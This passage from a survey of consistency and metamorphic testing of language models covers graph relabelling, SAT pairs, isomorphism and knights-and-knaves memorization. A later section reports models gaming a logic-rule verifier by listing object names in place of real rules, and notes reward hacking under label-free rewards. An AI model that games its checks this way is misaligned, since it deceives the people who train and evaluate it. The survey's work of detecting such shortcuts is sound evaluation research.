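The gpt-oss models also lost accuracy on several easy tasks after relabelling. Training on Erdős can't explain those losses, so they must have another cause.

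### Steadier answers after fine-tuning

A second measurement seems to contradict the first. For tasks with numerical answers, Herbst and colleagues measured the spread of a model's answers by taking the difference between its highest and lowest answer across the ten relabellings of a graph and dividing it by the range of answers for that task. A spread of 0 means the model always gave the same answer. The Qwen models generally had a larger spread than the G1 models, so fine-tuning made the answers less sensitive to the labels.

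The two results are compatible because the loss of accuracy compares the original numbering with random ones, while the spread compares only the random numberings with each other. A model that relied on a special numbering would lose that help in all ten relabellings, so its answers wouldn't necessarily vary more. The spread also excludes matching, because the answer there is a list of edges.

Herbst and colleagues attribute the smaller spread mostly to better problem solving. Suppose the right answer is 4 and the answers for the task range from 1 to 11. A model that solves all ten versions has a spread of 0, while one that guesses anything from 3 to 8 has a spread of 0.5. Training the second model to solve the problem would reduce its spread to 0 without teaching it anything about relabelling. The models with the smaller spread were typically also more accurate, which supports this reading.

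Some of the hardest tasks were exceptions, where fine-tuning reduced the spread without a meaningful gain in accuracy and so mostly made wrong answers more consistent. One of these tasks asks for a graph's global efficiency, a measure of how close its nodes are to one another, and G1-7B got only 1 percent of these questions right.

If fine-tuning had taught the models to understand graphs more generally, it should also have helped with new kinds of questions. Herbst and colleagues tested this with twelve tasks based on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a graph's matrices. (Eigenvalues are characteristic numbers of a matrix that don't change when the nodes are renumbered.) On the three hardest tasks, G1-7B had an average error of 40 percent, compared with 51 percent for Qwen-7B. On the three easiest, the errors were 21 and 20 percent respectively. On six of the twelve tasks, G1-7B did no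 better than a rule that always gives the average answer.

### Shuffled lists and doubled edges

Herbst and colleagues expected shuffling an edge list to cause lasting losses, because it scatters each node's neighbours. Their results for G1-7B on shortest paths agree well with this.

| Data structure | Sorted | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 74% | 49% |
| Adjacency list | 72% | 70% |

Shuffling an adjacency list reorders the nodes and each node's neighbours, but each node's neighbours are still listed together. Accuracy hardly fell after this change. With an adjacency matrix, accuracy was only 22 percent.

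However, the difference doesn't appear in every model. On the same task, gpt-oss-120b scored 98 percent on both sorted and shuffled edge lists, presumably because it can search a list of this size reliably. Shuffling also doesn't hurt every task that involves looking up neighbours. G1-3B traced breadth-first searches, which visit the nearest nodes first, correctly on 91 percent of the sorted lists and 94 percent of the shuffled ones.

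Herbst and colleagues also tried writing each edge in both directions, which puts all of a node's neighbours together but doubles the list's length. On questions about a graph's density (the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges), G1-3B's accuracy fell from 90 to 12 percent. The prompt stated that each edge appeared twice, but the model most likely counted the pairs in the list without halving the result. The accuracy of its base model, Qwen-3B, fell from 34 to 1 percent, so this error probably didn't come from training on Erdős.

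### Four text formats

For the third part, the text format, Herbst and colleagues compared the original Erdős text with JSON and with code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. They calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the four formats for each task, then averaged the results over the tasks.

| Model | Variation across formats, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 6.0 |
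| Qwen-7B | 5.9 |
| G1-3B | 9.7 |
| G1-7B | 10.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 |

The G1 models varied most. They did best on average with the Erdős format, the only one they saw in training, while Qwen-7B did best with JSON. The largest model averaged 88 percent in every format except PyG.

Most of the variation in the G1 models came from PyG, which does more than change the punctuation. It lists the first ends of all the edges, then all the second ends, so the path 1–2–3 becomes

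[1, 2, 2, 3], [2, 1, 3, 2].

To find the neighbours of node 2, a reader has to find 2 in the second and third places of the first list, then look up the same places in the second. PyG also includes every edge in both directions, so each list has 66 entries for a graph with 33 edges. Under Herbst and colleagues' division, this changes the edge encoding as well as the text format. G1-3B counted edges correctly in 97 percent of the original texts and 11 percent of the PyG ones, a drop similar to the one with doubled edge lists.

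The size of the variation also depends on a model's original accuracy. Qwen-3B answered only 24 percent of the original questions correctly, so its scores couldn't fall far. As a share of average accuracy in the original format, the variation is about 15 percent for both G1 models, 17 percent for Qwen-7B and 25 percent for Qwen-3B. By this measure, fine-tuning didn't make the models more sensitive to format, although it made the losses larger in absolute terms. The variation for gpt-oss-120b is about 4 percent, making it the steadiest model by both measures.

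### A language model with a graph module

Another approach is to give the language model a component that, by design, ignores how the nodes are numbered. In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) built such a model, GREG, from the trained G1-7B.

GREG's prompt lists the nodes but not the edges. A graph neural network followed by a second graph-processing network reads the edges directly and passes information about each node's place in the graph to every layer of the language model. The first network starts from random values to distinguish nodes that would otherwise look alike, and averages the results over several draws to avoid favouring any numbering. The language model's attention between node names is also limited to nodes at most three steps apart.

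On the ordinary Erdős test, GREG and G1-7B performed about equally well overall, though GREG was worse at counting edges. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues then renumbered the nodes and shuffled the edge lists. G1-7B lost 15 percentage points, while GREG performed nearly as well as before.

Replacing the node numbers with hexadecimal codes, which mix digits with the letters a to f, made both models do much worse, though GREG kept more of its accuracy. The graph module can't prevent this drop, because the language model still has to read the node names in some order and write them in its answer. Neither model had trained on such names, and longer codes are easier to miscopy, so the drop doesn't show that the models had relied on numerical order.

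The 15-point loss is hard to interpret because the node numbers and the edge order changed together. New numbers can remove a regularity, such as the consecutively numbered sides in the matching task, while shuffled edges make neighbours harder to find. Herbst and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of shuffling could be large, since shuffling alone lowered G1-7B's score on shortest paths by 25 points, but that is only one task. The two effects also don't simply add up. If a shortcut needs both consecutive numbers and an ordered edge list, either change removes it, and making the other change as well causes no further loss.

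The comparison with GREG has the same problem. GREG's prompt contains no edge list, so shuffling the edges can't affect it, whereas G1-7B is exposed to both the shuffling and the renumbering. GREG's advantage may therefore come from not depending on the numbering, from not having to search a shuffled list, or from both. Testing G1-7B on the same renumbered graphs with the edges sorted would show how much of its loss comes from the renumbering alone.

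## Problems changed so that the answer must change

A model that calls every graph connected passes any relabelling test, because its answer never changes. To catch such a model, the tester needs a small edit that changes the correct answer, such as deleting the only edge between two halves of a graph. If the model says "connected" both before and after the edit, at least one of its answers is wrong.

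Changing a problem so that its answer must change also gives a metamorphic relation, but one that requires the two outputs to differ instead of being equal. This kind of relation takes more work to set up. Renaming preserves the answer to every instance, so a single proof is enough, but whether deleting an edge disconnects a graph depends on the other edges, so the tester usually has to run a solver on each edited instance.

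### One negation sign

Consider the formula

(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c).

The first two clauses force a to be true and the last two force it to be false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If the tester removes one negation sign, turning the last clause into a ∨ ¬c, setting a and c to true satisfies the formula. Renaming all three variables and shuffling the clauses changes much more of the text but does not change the answer.

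A model can pass this test with a faulty rule. Suppose it labels a formula unsatisfiable whenever the number of negation signs is even. It gets both versions right, since they have four signs and three, and it also passes every test based on renaming and shuffling. But if the tester repeats the clause a ∨ ¬b in the original formula, which doesn't affect the correct answer, there are five signs and the model answers "satisfiable". A sound evaluation therefore needs edits that preserve the answer, to catch models that respond to the wrong features, as well as edits that change it, to catch models that ignore the problem.

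A consistency test also needs a balance of correct answers. *FormInv* (2026) rewords mathematical statements and asks models whether they are true. Most of its original statements were true, so a model inclined to say "true" could have looked consistent. The study therefore added a balanced set of 316 true and 350 false items. Claude Sonnet was consistent on 74 percent of the true statements and Claude Haiku on 50 percent. On the false statements, Sonnet was consistent on 86 percent and Haiku on 82 percent. Most of the difference between the two models thus came from the true statements.

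*VisualFLIP* (2026) edits pictures so that the correct answer changes, for example by changing the number of tiger faces in a cluttered scene. It treats an unchanged answer as direct evidence that the model didn't use the edited detail. This inference is a little too strong, because a model can recount the faces and mistakenly arrive at the old number.

### The same kind of edit with and without a new answer

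If a model fails after an answer-changing edit, it may be repeating a memorized answer, or the edit may have made the problem harder. A useful control is an edit of the same kind that leaves the answer unchanged.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, use this control on logic problems. They change an operator in the underlying formula, such as "less than" to "greater than", and a solver recomputes the answer. A language model then revises the sentence to match, so that a blue book to the right of a yellow one moves to its left. Every edit changes the problem's meaning, but not always its answer. If a model does worse only when the answer changes, it is probably giving the original answer.

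Thatikonda and colleagues found that models sometimes adapted correctly to an edit but often failed to follow its consequences. They suggest that some failures occurred because the models relied on familiar answers. The models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

They also made several edits in a row, each of which preserved the answer. On the FOLIO problems, the accuracy of Gemma3-27B stayed between 81 and 82 percent, while individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. Accuracy was stable partly because a problem that allows no further edits is still counted with its original result.

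### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable partners

A bias towards one answer can produce very high or very low accuracy, depending on how often that answer is correct. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave models random 3SAT formulas, in which every clause has three literals. When such formulas have many variables, most are satisfiable (have a solution) if the ratio of clauses to variables is below about 4.26, and most are unsatisfiable if it is above. With 75 variables and a ratio of 3.5, most models got nearly everything right. At ratios of 5.0 and above, most got nearly everything wrong, because they called almost every formula satisfiable. GPT-5 (August 2025) and o1 (December 2024) did much better than the rest at these higher ratios.

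Zhang and colleagues then built pairs with opposite answers. For each number of variables, they collected 70 unsatisfiable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, where most random formulas are satisfiable. To make a satisfiable partner, their program flips the sign of one literal. If that doesn't work, it replaces a literal with another variable, and as a last resort it deletes a clause. It stops as soon as a conventional solver, MiniSat, finds a solution. The model receives each formula in a separate prompt, so it can't compare the two.

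These partners are more constrained than typical satisfiable formulas. When the edit affects a single clause, any solution to the new formula must violate the old version of that clause, because otherwise it would also solve the original formula, which has no solution. All three literals of the old clause must therefore be false, which fixes the values of three variables in every solution. In the small example above, the old clause ¬a ∨ ¬c is false only when a and c are both true, as they are in the solution.

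### Scoring the pairs

For pair i, let Aᵢ be 1 if the model correctly calls the satisfiable formula satisfiable, and 0 otherwise. Let Bᵢ be 1 if it correctly calls the partner unsatisfiable. With M pairs, the paired score, which Zhang and colleagues call the accurate differentiation rate, is

ADR = (A₁B₁ + … + A_M B_M) / M.

This is pair accuracy again, except that the two right answers are now different.

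| How the model answers | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each formula | 50% | 25% |
| Gets every satisfiable formula and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones right | 80% | 60% |

The first two models have the same accuracy, although one gives the same answer whatever the formula is and the other answers at random. The second row gives the baseline for random answers, a paired score of 25 percent. A score well below that usually means that a model strongly prefers one answer.

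The two measures limit each other. Since a pair with two right answers counts fully towards both,

2 × accuracy − 1 ≤ ADR ≤ accuracy.

The paired score is lower than the accuracy whenever a model gets only one formula of a pair right, so a gap between the two doesn't necessarily mean the model has a hidden weakness. In a small additional test on graph colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77 percent and a paired score of 60 percent, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that accuracy can overstate reasoning ability. But a model that gets each answer right 77 percent of the time, independently of the other, would get both right 59 percent of the time, so the paired score adds very little here. It is most useful when an accuracy near 50 percent could mean either guessing or a fixed answer.

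### Results by size and type of problem

On the smallest 3SAT formulas, paired scores were close to 100 percent. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was around 50 percent accurate, and paired scores were often below 20 percent, which suggests a strong preference for one answer.

GPT-5 scored 79 percent on SAT problems with 25 variables, with a standard error of about 5 points for 70 pairs. With 50 variables it scored 35 percent, but only about 20 percent of its runs finished before the time limit. If this test also used 70 pairs, GPT-5 can have answered both problems in at most about 14 of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models don't solve SAT reliably at scale, but their results show this only for 2025 models within these limits on time and cost.

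They also tested 2SAT, where every clause has two literals, as in the small example. Conventional programs can solve 2SAT quickly even for very large formulas. GPT-5's paired score stayed high up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. The score of DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) failed almost all pairs beyond 10 variables. GPT-5 could evidently read such formulas and recognise contradictions, so its trouble with larger 3SAT formulas probably came from the amount of search they require.

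Translating the 3SAT formulas into vertex cover problems made them harder. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. A standard method turns a formula into a graph and a number k so that the graph has a cover of at most k nodes exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With 25 variables, GPT-5's paired score fell from 79 percent on the formulas to about 27 percent on the graphs, which is roughly what coin tosses would give. The greater length of the graph problems may explain part of the drop, since the textbook version of the translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 88 clauses into a graph with 314 nodes and 553 edges.

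Overall, the models gave the same answer to a formula and its graph 75.3 percent of the time. When the answers differed, the answer to the formula was right 73 percent of the time. For formulas translated into three-dimensional packing problems, agreement was 80.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable decision rules across representations, but a model that always answers "yes" would also agree with itself every time.

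Requiring a witness, in this case a value for every variable, also rules out lucky guesses. The prompts asked for one whenever a model answered "satisfiable", and models with higher paired scores were more likely to give values that satisfied the formula. An unsatisfiable formula has no such witness, and even the shortest proof of unsatisfiability can be extremely long, so the pairs are most useful for testing answers of "unsatisfiable".

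### Graphs that models call different

The preferred answer can also be "no". *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) tested three models on whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one can turn it into the other. The test set had 400 pairs of different graphs with 8 to 15 nodes, and 400 pairs made up of a random graph with 5, 10, 15 or 20 nodes and a relabelled copy of it. Each model received every pair in three text formats and with two prompts, one brief and one that explained that node labels are arbitrary. The table gives the range over these six conditions.

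| Model | Different pairs rejected | Relabelled copies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.5–100% | 0–18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0–0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5–100% | 2.0–39.2% |

In a quarter of the non-isomorphic pairs, the two graphs had the same number of nodes and edges and the same list of neighbour counts, so simple counting couldn't tell them apart. The models still rejected between 88 and 100 percent of these pairs (middle column). However, a model that always answered "non-isomorphic" would reject them all, and Gemini came very close to doing that. In its best conditions, it recognised one relabelled copy out of 400.

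The average of the two columns in each condition is between 49.8 and 68.7 percent, and always giving the same answer would score 50. Llama did best with the detailed prompt and a format that lists the first ends of all edges and then the second ends. It said "isomorphic" for 39.2 percent of the relabelled copies and only 1.8 percent of the different pairs, so its answers depended on something in the graphs. It recognised only 6.0 percent of the copies with the brief prompt and the same format, and 4.5 percent with the detailed prompt and an adjacency matrix.

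These results don't show that the new labels caused the failures. Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they never gave a model two identical copies of a graph. That test would show whether Gemini is biased toward answering "non-isomorphic" or fails only when the labels change. The two sets of graphs also differ in size, and the study doesn't report recognition rates by size, so Llama's successes may have come mostly from graphs with five nodes.

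A fairer comparison would move one edge in each relabelled copy and check that the result is no longer isomorphic to the original. Both sets would then have the same numbers of nodes and edges.

The models also had to answer with only a label, without working through the problem, which would make comparing two 20-node graphs difficult for anyone. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The study therefore provides little evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering.

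### Knights, knaves and six edits

Researchers have also used answer-changing edits to look for memorization. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." The only solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave.

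Their program can edit a puzzle in six ways.

| Edit | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change one claim | Oliver says "Jacob is a knight" instead of "Jacob is a knave" | Both are knights |
| Replace a statement | Oliver says "If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight" | Both are knights |
| Use uncommon names | Oliver becomes Zephyr | Same roles, new names |
| Rename the roles | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Same roles, new words |
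| Reorder the statements | Jacob speaks first | Unchanged |
| Flip the roles | Knaves tell the truth and knights lie | "Knight" and "knave" trade places |

For the first two edits, a solver checks that the new puzzle has exactly one solution and that this solution differs from the original one. The program tries up to 2,000 random changes to find a suitable puzzle. The other four edits change only the text, not the logic.

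Edits that change a puzzle's solution reveal more about memorization than edits that only change names. A model that has stored "first person knight, second person knave" can recognise the puzzle despite new names and give the right answer from memory, but that answer is wrong once the solution changes.

### The memorization score

Xie and colleagues define their memorization score as

accuracy × (1 − CR),

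where CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after an edit. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and then fails 20 of those 80 after the edit, CR is 0.75 and the score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The score is therefore just the share of all puzzles that go from right to wrong.

Like the violation rate, this score is affected by chance variation. A model with a 0.5 probability of solving each puzzle, edited or not, would score about 0.25 even if it had memorized nothing.

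This matters for the results before fine-tuning. In 2024, none of eleven models solved more than 70 percent of the two-person puzzles or 11 percent of the eight-person ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a memorization score above 0.3 on three-person puzzles, which Xie and colleagues regard as a sign of memorization. But there were only 100 puzzles of each size, so the standard error is between 4 and 5 points, and 0.3 isn't far above what an inconsistent model could get by chance. The puzzles were also newly generated, so the model had probably never seen most of them.

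The evidence after fine-tuning is stronger because Xie and colleagues knew which puzzles the models had been trained on. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 puzzles of each size (200 for two people). GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles with three or five people. Memorization scores reached about 0.5 on the training puzzles with eight people. When a puzzle that a model had solved was edited, the model was generally more likely to fail if the original came from the training set than if it was new, especially with five or eight people. There was little difference with three people.

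Scores were higher when edits changed the solution than when they changed only the names or the order. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models could apply what they had learned to a differently worded puzzle. They may be right, but a model that recognised the puzzle and recalled its answer would show the same pattern.

When the roles were flipped, the fine-tuned models solved almost none of the puzzles, and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the common association of knights with honesty, so the result reflects the meaning of the words more than memorized puzzles.

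### How the score can rise while a model improves

Suppose that before training, a model solves 10 of the 100 training puzzles and fails 6 of those 10 after an edit, so its memorization score is 0.06. After training, it solves all 100 and fails 50 after an edit, so its score is 0.5. By this measure it memorizes far more than before, but it also solves 50 edited puzzles, whose answers it can't have memorized because the edits changed them. The share of solved puzzles that it fails after an edit has fallen from 60 to 50 percent.

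GPT-4o-mini followed this pattern. As its training continued, its memorization score rose, while the share of solved puzzles it got wrong after an edit tended to fall. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Eight people can be knights or knaves in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so guessing can't explain this. The same model solved about 90 percent of puzzles with four or five people, sizes not in its training set.

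A model that scores high on its training puzzles by recalling some of the answers may also have learned a general method that it uses on the others. To measure how well that method works, the tester has to test the model on new or edited puzzles.

### The score in reinforcement learning

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different group, applied the memorization score to RLVR in *Logic-RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19 to 89 percent, and its accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which weren't in the training set, rose from 1 to 67 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, solved 83 percent of the eight-person puzzles without this training, so the 2024 results were already out of date.

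For comparison, Xie, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own shortest correct response to each puzzle. They measured the memorization score by replacing one person's statement or reordering the statements in the training puzzles. Fine-tuning raised the score quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, while the score barely rose and sometimes fell. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning leads the model to memorize, while reinforcement learning leads it to generalize.

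The score exaggerates this contrast. A puzzle counts towards the score only if the model fails the edited version, so a model that solves 90 percent of the edited puzzles can't score above 0.1. A low score after reinforcement learning partly reflects the model's higher accuracy. Choosing the shortest answers may also have discouraged the fine-tuned model from working through the puzzles, whereas responses grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens during reinforcement learning.

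Later studies of other tasks also question the general conclusion. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that the accuracy of fine-tuned models under changed instructions typically rose briefly during training and then fell almost to zero. It attributes this to training on a single fixed prompt. To test this explanation, it gave models new instructions but scored their answers by the old rules, so a model that ignored the change would still earn credit. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in mathematical reasoning when both used the same number of questions. The poor result for fine-tuning in the knights-and-knaves experiment may therefore be due more to the examples used than to the training method.

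## Rewarding only solutions that survive renaming

A consistency test normally poses the problem to the model a second time. If the answer is a general rule, the tester can ask once and check that answer on a renamed copy of the problem. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) call this Isomorphic Perturbation Testing in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They used it to test whether models had worked out a rule or only listed the examples they were given, and then as a reward in training.

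### One answer, two checks

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark of generated logic problems. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. It writes the rule as a small logic program so the verifier can run it. Here is a made-up problem with four trains of one car each.

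| Train | Car | Colour | Load | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | barrels | east |
| train1 | car1 | red | coal | east |
| train2 | car2 | blue | grain | west |
| train3 | car3 | green | timber | west |

The rule "a train goes east if it carries a red car" sorts the four trains correctly, but so does the answer "train0 and train1 go east". An ordinary verifier runs each answer on the trains, compares the directions and gives both full credit. Comparing the answer with a stored rule wouldn't work, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

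The isomorphic verifier gives every train and car a new name, keeps the colours, loads and directions, and runs the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the copy has no train called train0. An answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut.

The tester queries the model only once and never shows it the copy, so chance differences between two responses can't affect the comparison, and the tester doesn't need the repeated prompts that other consistency tests require as a baseline. But the verdict applies only to that one answer, and the model might find a proper rule on another run.

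An earlier section tested verifiers by renaming the answer along with the instance. Here the answer must stay unchanged, because otherwise the list would become "t1 and t2 go east" and pass. A correct rule contains no names, so renaming the objects should not change it. The check therefore suits tasks whose answer is a rule or a program. It would wrongly reject a correct path through a graph, because the path names its nodes, and it would give a yes-or-no answer the same verdict on both versions.

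### Bad rules that pass

The next table shows the results for four answers to the train problem. For the last column, the generator samples new trains and labels them using the hidden rule, "carries a red car".

| Answer | Original | Only trains renamed | Trains and cars renamed | New trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a red car | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Is train0 or train1 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
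| Contains car0 or car1 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Carries barrels or coal | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

GPT-5 gave an answer like the third one, writing what looked like a rule but with conditions that only listed particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. The output alone doesn't show that, because the model may have been trying to write something in the form of a rule.

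The new names also have to differ from the old ones. If the tester only shuffled the four old train names, "train0 or train1" would still be right in one shuffle out of six.

The answer "carries barrels or coal" just lists one coincidental attribute for each eastbound train. It is as useless as a list of names, but renaming can't expose it because it contains no names. The tester could limit the length of the rule, since the task asks for a short one, or try it on new trains, such as one with a red car full of grain. New trains can be an unfair test, though. If the problem had shown only train0 and train2, "red" and "barrels" would have been equally good guesses.

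### Shortcuts on 1,000 tasks

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows the number of shortcuts. The last column is the share of tasks that the model solved with a rule that survived renaming, averaged over the tiers.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 82% |
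| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 | 47% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 39% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |

The paper's text gives 84 shortcuts for GPT-5 mini at high effort, but the entries in its table add up to 83. Eight other models used no shortcuts: three Ministral-3 models, the chat version of GPT-5, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo.

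Shortcuts became much more common as the tasks got harder. Of the 500 shortcuts in the table, 459 were in the two harder tiers. GPT-5 nano accounts for 331 of these, but GPT-5 mini at high effort shows the same pattern, with 82 of its 83 shortcuts in those tiers.

An ordinary verifier would have counted the shortcuts as solutions. GPT-5 nano's score would have risen from 47 to 84 percent, slightly above GPT-5's. In the hardest tier it would have risen from 3 to 77 percent, while GPT-5's stayed at about 50.

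GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the extra computation to find ways to exploit the verifier. However, the model also found proper rules for about 250 more tasks at high effort than at low effort, three times the increase in shortcuts.

### How closely shortcuts follow RLVR

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their results only partly support this. Every model that used shortcuts was trained with RLVR or presumed to be, yet OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B were also trained that way and used none. The paper marks the OpenAI models' training method as presumed. Of the six models whose training is known, only OLMo-3.1 32B used any shortcuts.

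The three Ministral models, which the paper classes as reasoning models without RLVR, are also a weak comparison. Only 47 to 61 percent of their answers were valid logic programs, so there were fewer answers in which a shortcut could succeed.

The comparison between the two 32B models is more informative. According to Helff and colleagues, OLMo-3.1 had the same training setup as OLMo-3 but a longer period of RLVR, and the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13. If both models were equally prone to shortcuts, the chance of all 13 coming from the same model would be about 1 in 4,000. But this is a single pair of models, and the longer training also had other effects. OLMo-3.1 solved only 81 percent of the basic tasks, compared with 99 percent for OLMo-3.

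### Two runs with different verifiers

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in whether the ordinary verifier or the isomorphic verifier supplied the reward. They tracked both rewards throughout both runs. The maximum reward was 10.

In the run with the ordinary verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary reward kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

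This is expected, because a list of trains earns full reward in the first run and nothing in the second. The experiment shows that training with an ordinary verifier can lead a model of this kind to use shortcuts. It also helps explain why the released OLMo-3 7B used none despite its RLVR training, since shortcut use probably depends on which answers the verifier rewards.

One run per condition can't show how often this happens or how soon. The point at which a model first tries a list may depend on luck, and another run might have reached it much earlier or not at all. A gap near zero doesn't show that the second model got better at finding rules, because a model that solved nothing would also have no gap. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of task and that larger models may behave differently.

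The isomorphic verifier needs only one more run of a program, so adding it wherever answers shouldn't contain names takes little compute. It also fits Ray's advice to compare permissive and strict verifiers before training starts.

### Random names in the training data

Randomly relabelling every training instance, as described in the section on generators, wouldn't prevent the train shortcut, because the model reads the new names in the prompt and can list those instead. The isomorphic check works because the model has to answer without seeing the names in the copy.

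Random names do help against patterns that recur from one instance to the next, like the consecutive numbering that G1 probably learned to use in matching problems. Jiang and Zhai found such a pattern in an early version of their generator. Each puzzle about people standing in a line began with a list of their names in the order in which they stood. After fine-tuning on these puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B got at least 99 percent right at every length. When the names were in random order, it got 62 percent of the original puzzles and 66 percent of the reworded ones right, compared with 57 and 63 percent before fine-tuning.

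With the ordered lists, the fine-tuned model gave the same answer to both wordings 99.9 percent of the time. This agreement didn't reveal the problem because rewording the statements didn't change the list of names. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 90.5 percent with ordered lists and 77.3 percent with shuffled ones, without any fine-tuning.

In *GRAIN*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of varied names in reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to extract a graph from a text and pass it to a conventional solver. Each graph appeared in eight versions, combining two kinds of text (a plain problem and a realistic story) with four ways of naming the nodes. The table shows the results of leaving out one part of the training.

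| Training | Accuracy | Variance across naming schemes (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.76% | 4.64 |
| Without varied names | 79.21% | 341.83 |
| Without a reward for the extracted graph | 84.73% | 14.65 |

The complete system reached 95.76 percent in the paper's main results. The standard deviation between naming schemes rose from about 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points when the training names weren't varied.

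The reward for the extracted graph is the number of edges it shares with the true graph, divided by the number of edges that appear in either. If the true graph has three edges and the model extracts two of them plus a wrong one, the reward is 2/4 = 0.5. The training program matches the names first, so the reward doesn't depend on them. Without this reward, the share of graphs the model extracted perfectly fell from 97 to 63 percent.

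Varied names alone were not enough. A version that only imitated worked examples from the varied training set scored 89.1 percent, but 15.8 points lower on unfamiliar stories and names. With reinforcement learning, the drop was 7.8 points. The model only had to read the graph correctly, because the solver found the shortest path, so these results don't show that varied names would help a model that has to find the path itself.

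### Why agreement alone rewards a constant answer

A third approach rewards the model for giving matching answers to different versions of a problem. The attraction is that this takes no answer key. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the source instance with probability p and to the follow-up instance with probability p′. If the right answers are the same, the expected reward for agreement is

pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′).

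This formula doesn't include the right answer. A model that gets each version right 80 percent of the time, independently, earns 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that answers "yes" to everything earns 1, the maximum.

Training doesn't necessarily end there. If p and p′ are equal, the reward grows as they move away from ½ in either direction, so training tends to push the model towards the answer it already gives more often on each question. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on seven questions and 0.4 on three. Its average accuracy is 54 percent. If training makes it always give its more frequent answer, accuracy rises to 70 percent, although the model has learned nothing new and now always fails the last three questions.

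Rewarding answers that match a majority vote has a similar effect. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that several studies of such label-free rewards report eventual collapse or reward hacking. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by pairing each mathematics question with a rephrased version and using the most common answer to one version as the answer key for the other. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on four problem sets after training with different rewards.

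| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Matches the true answer | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Matches the vote on the same version | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
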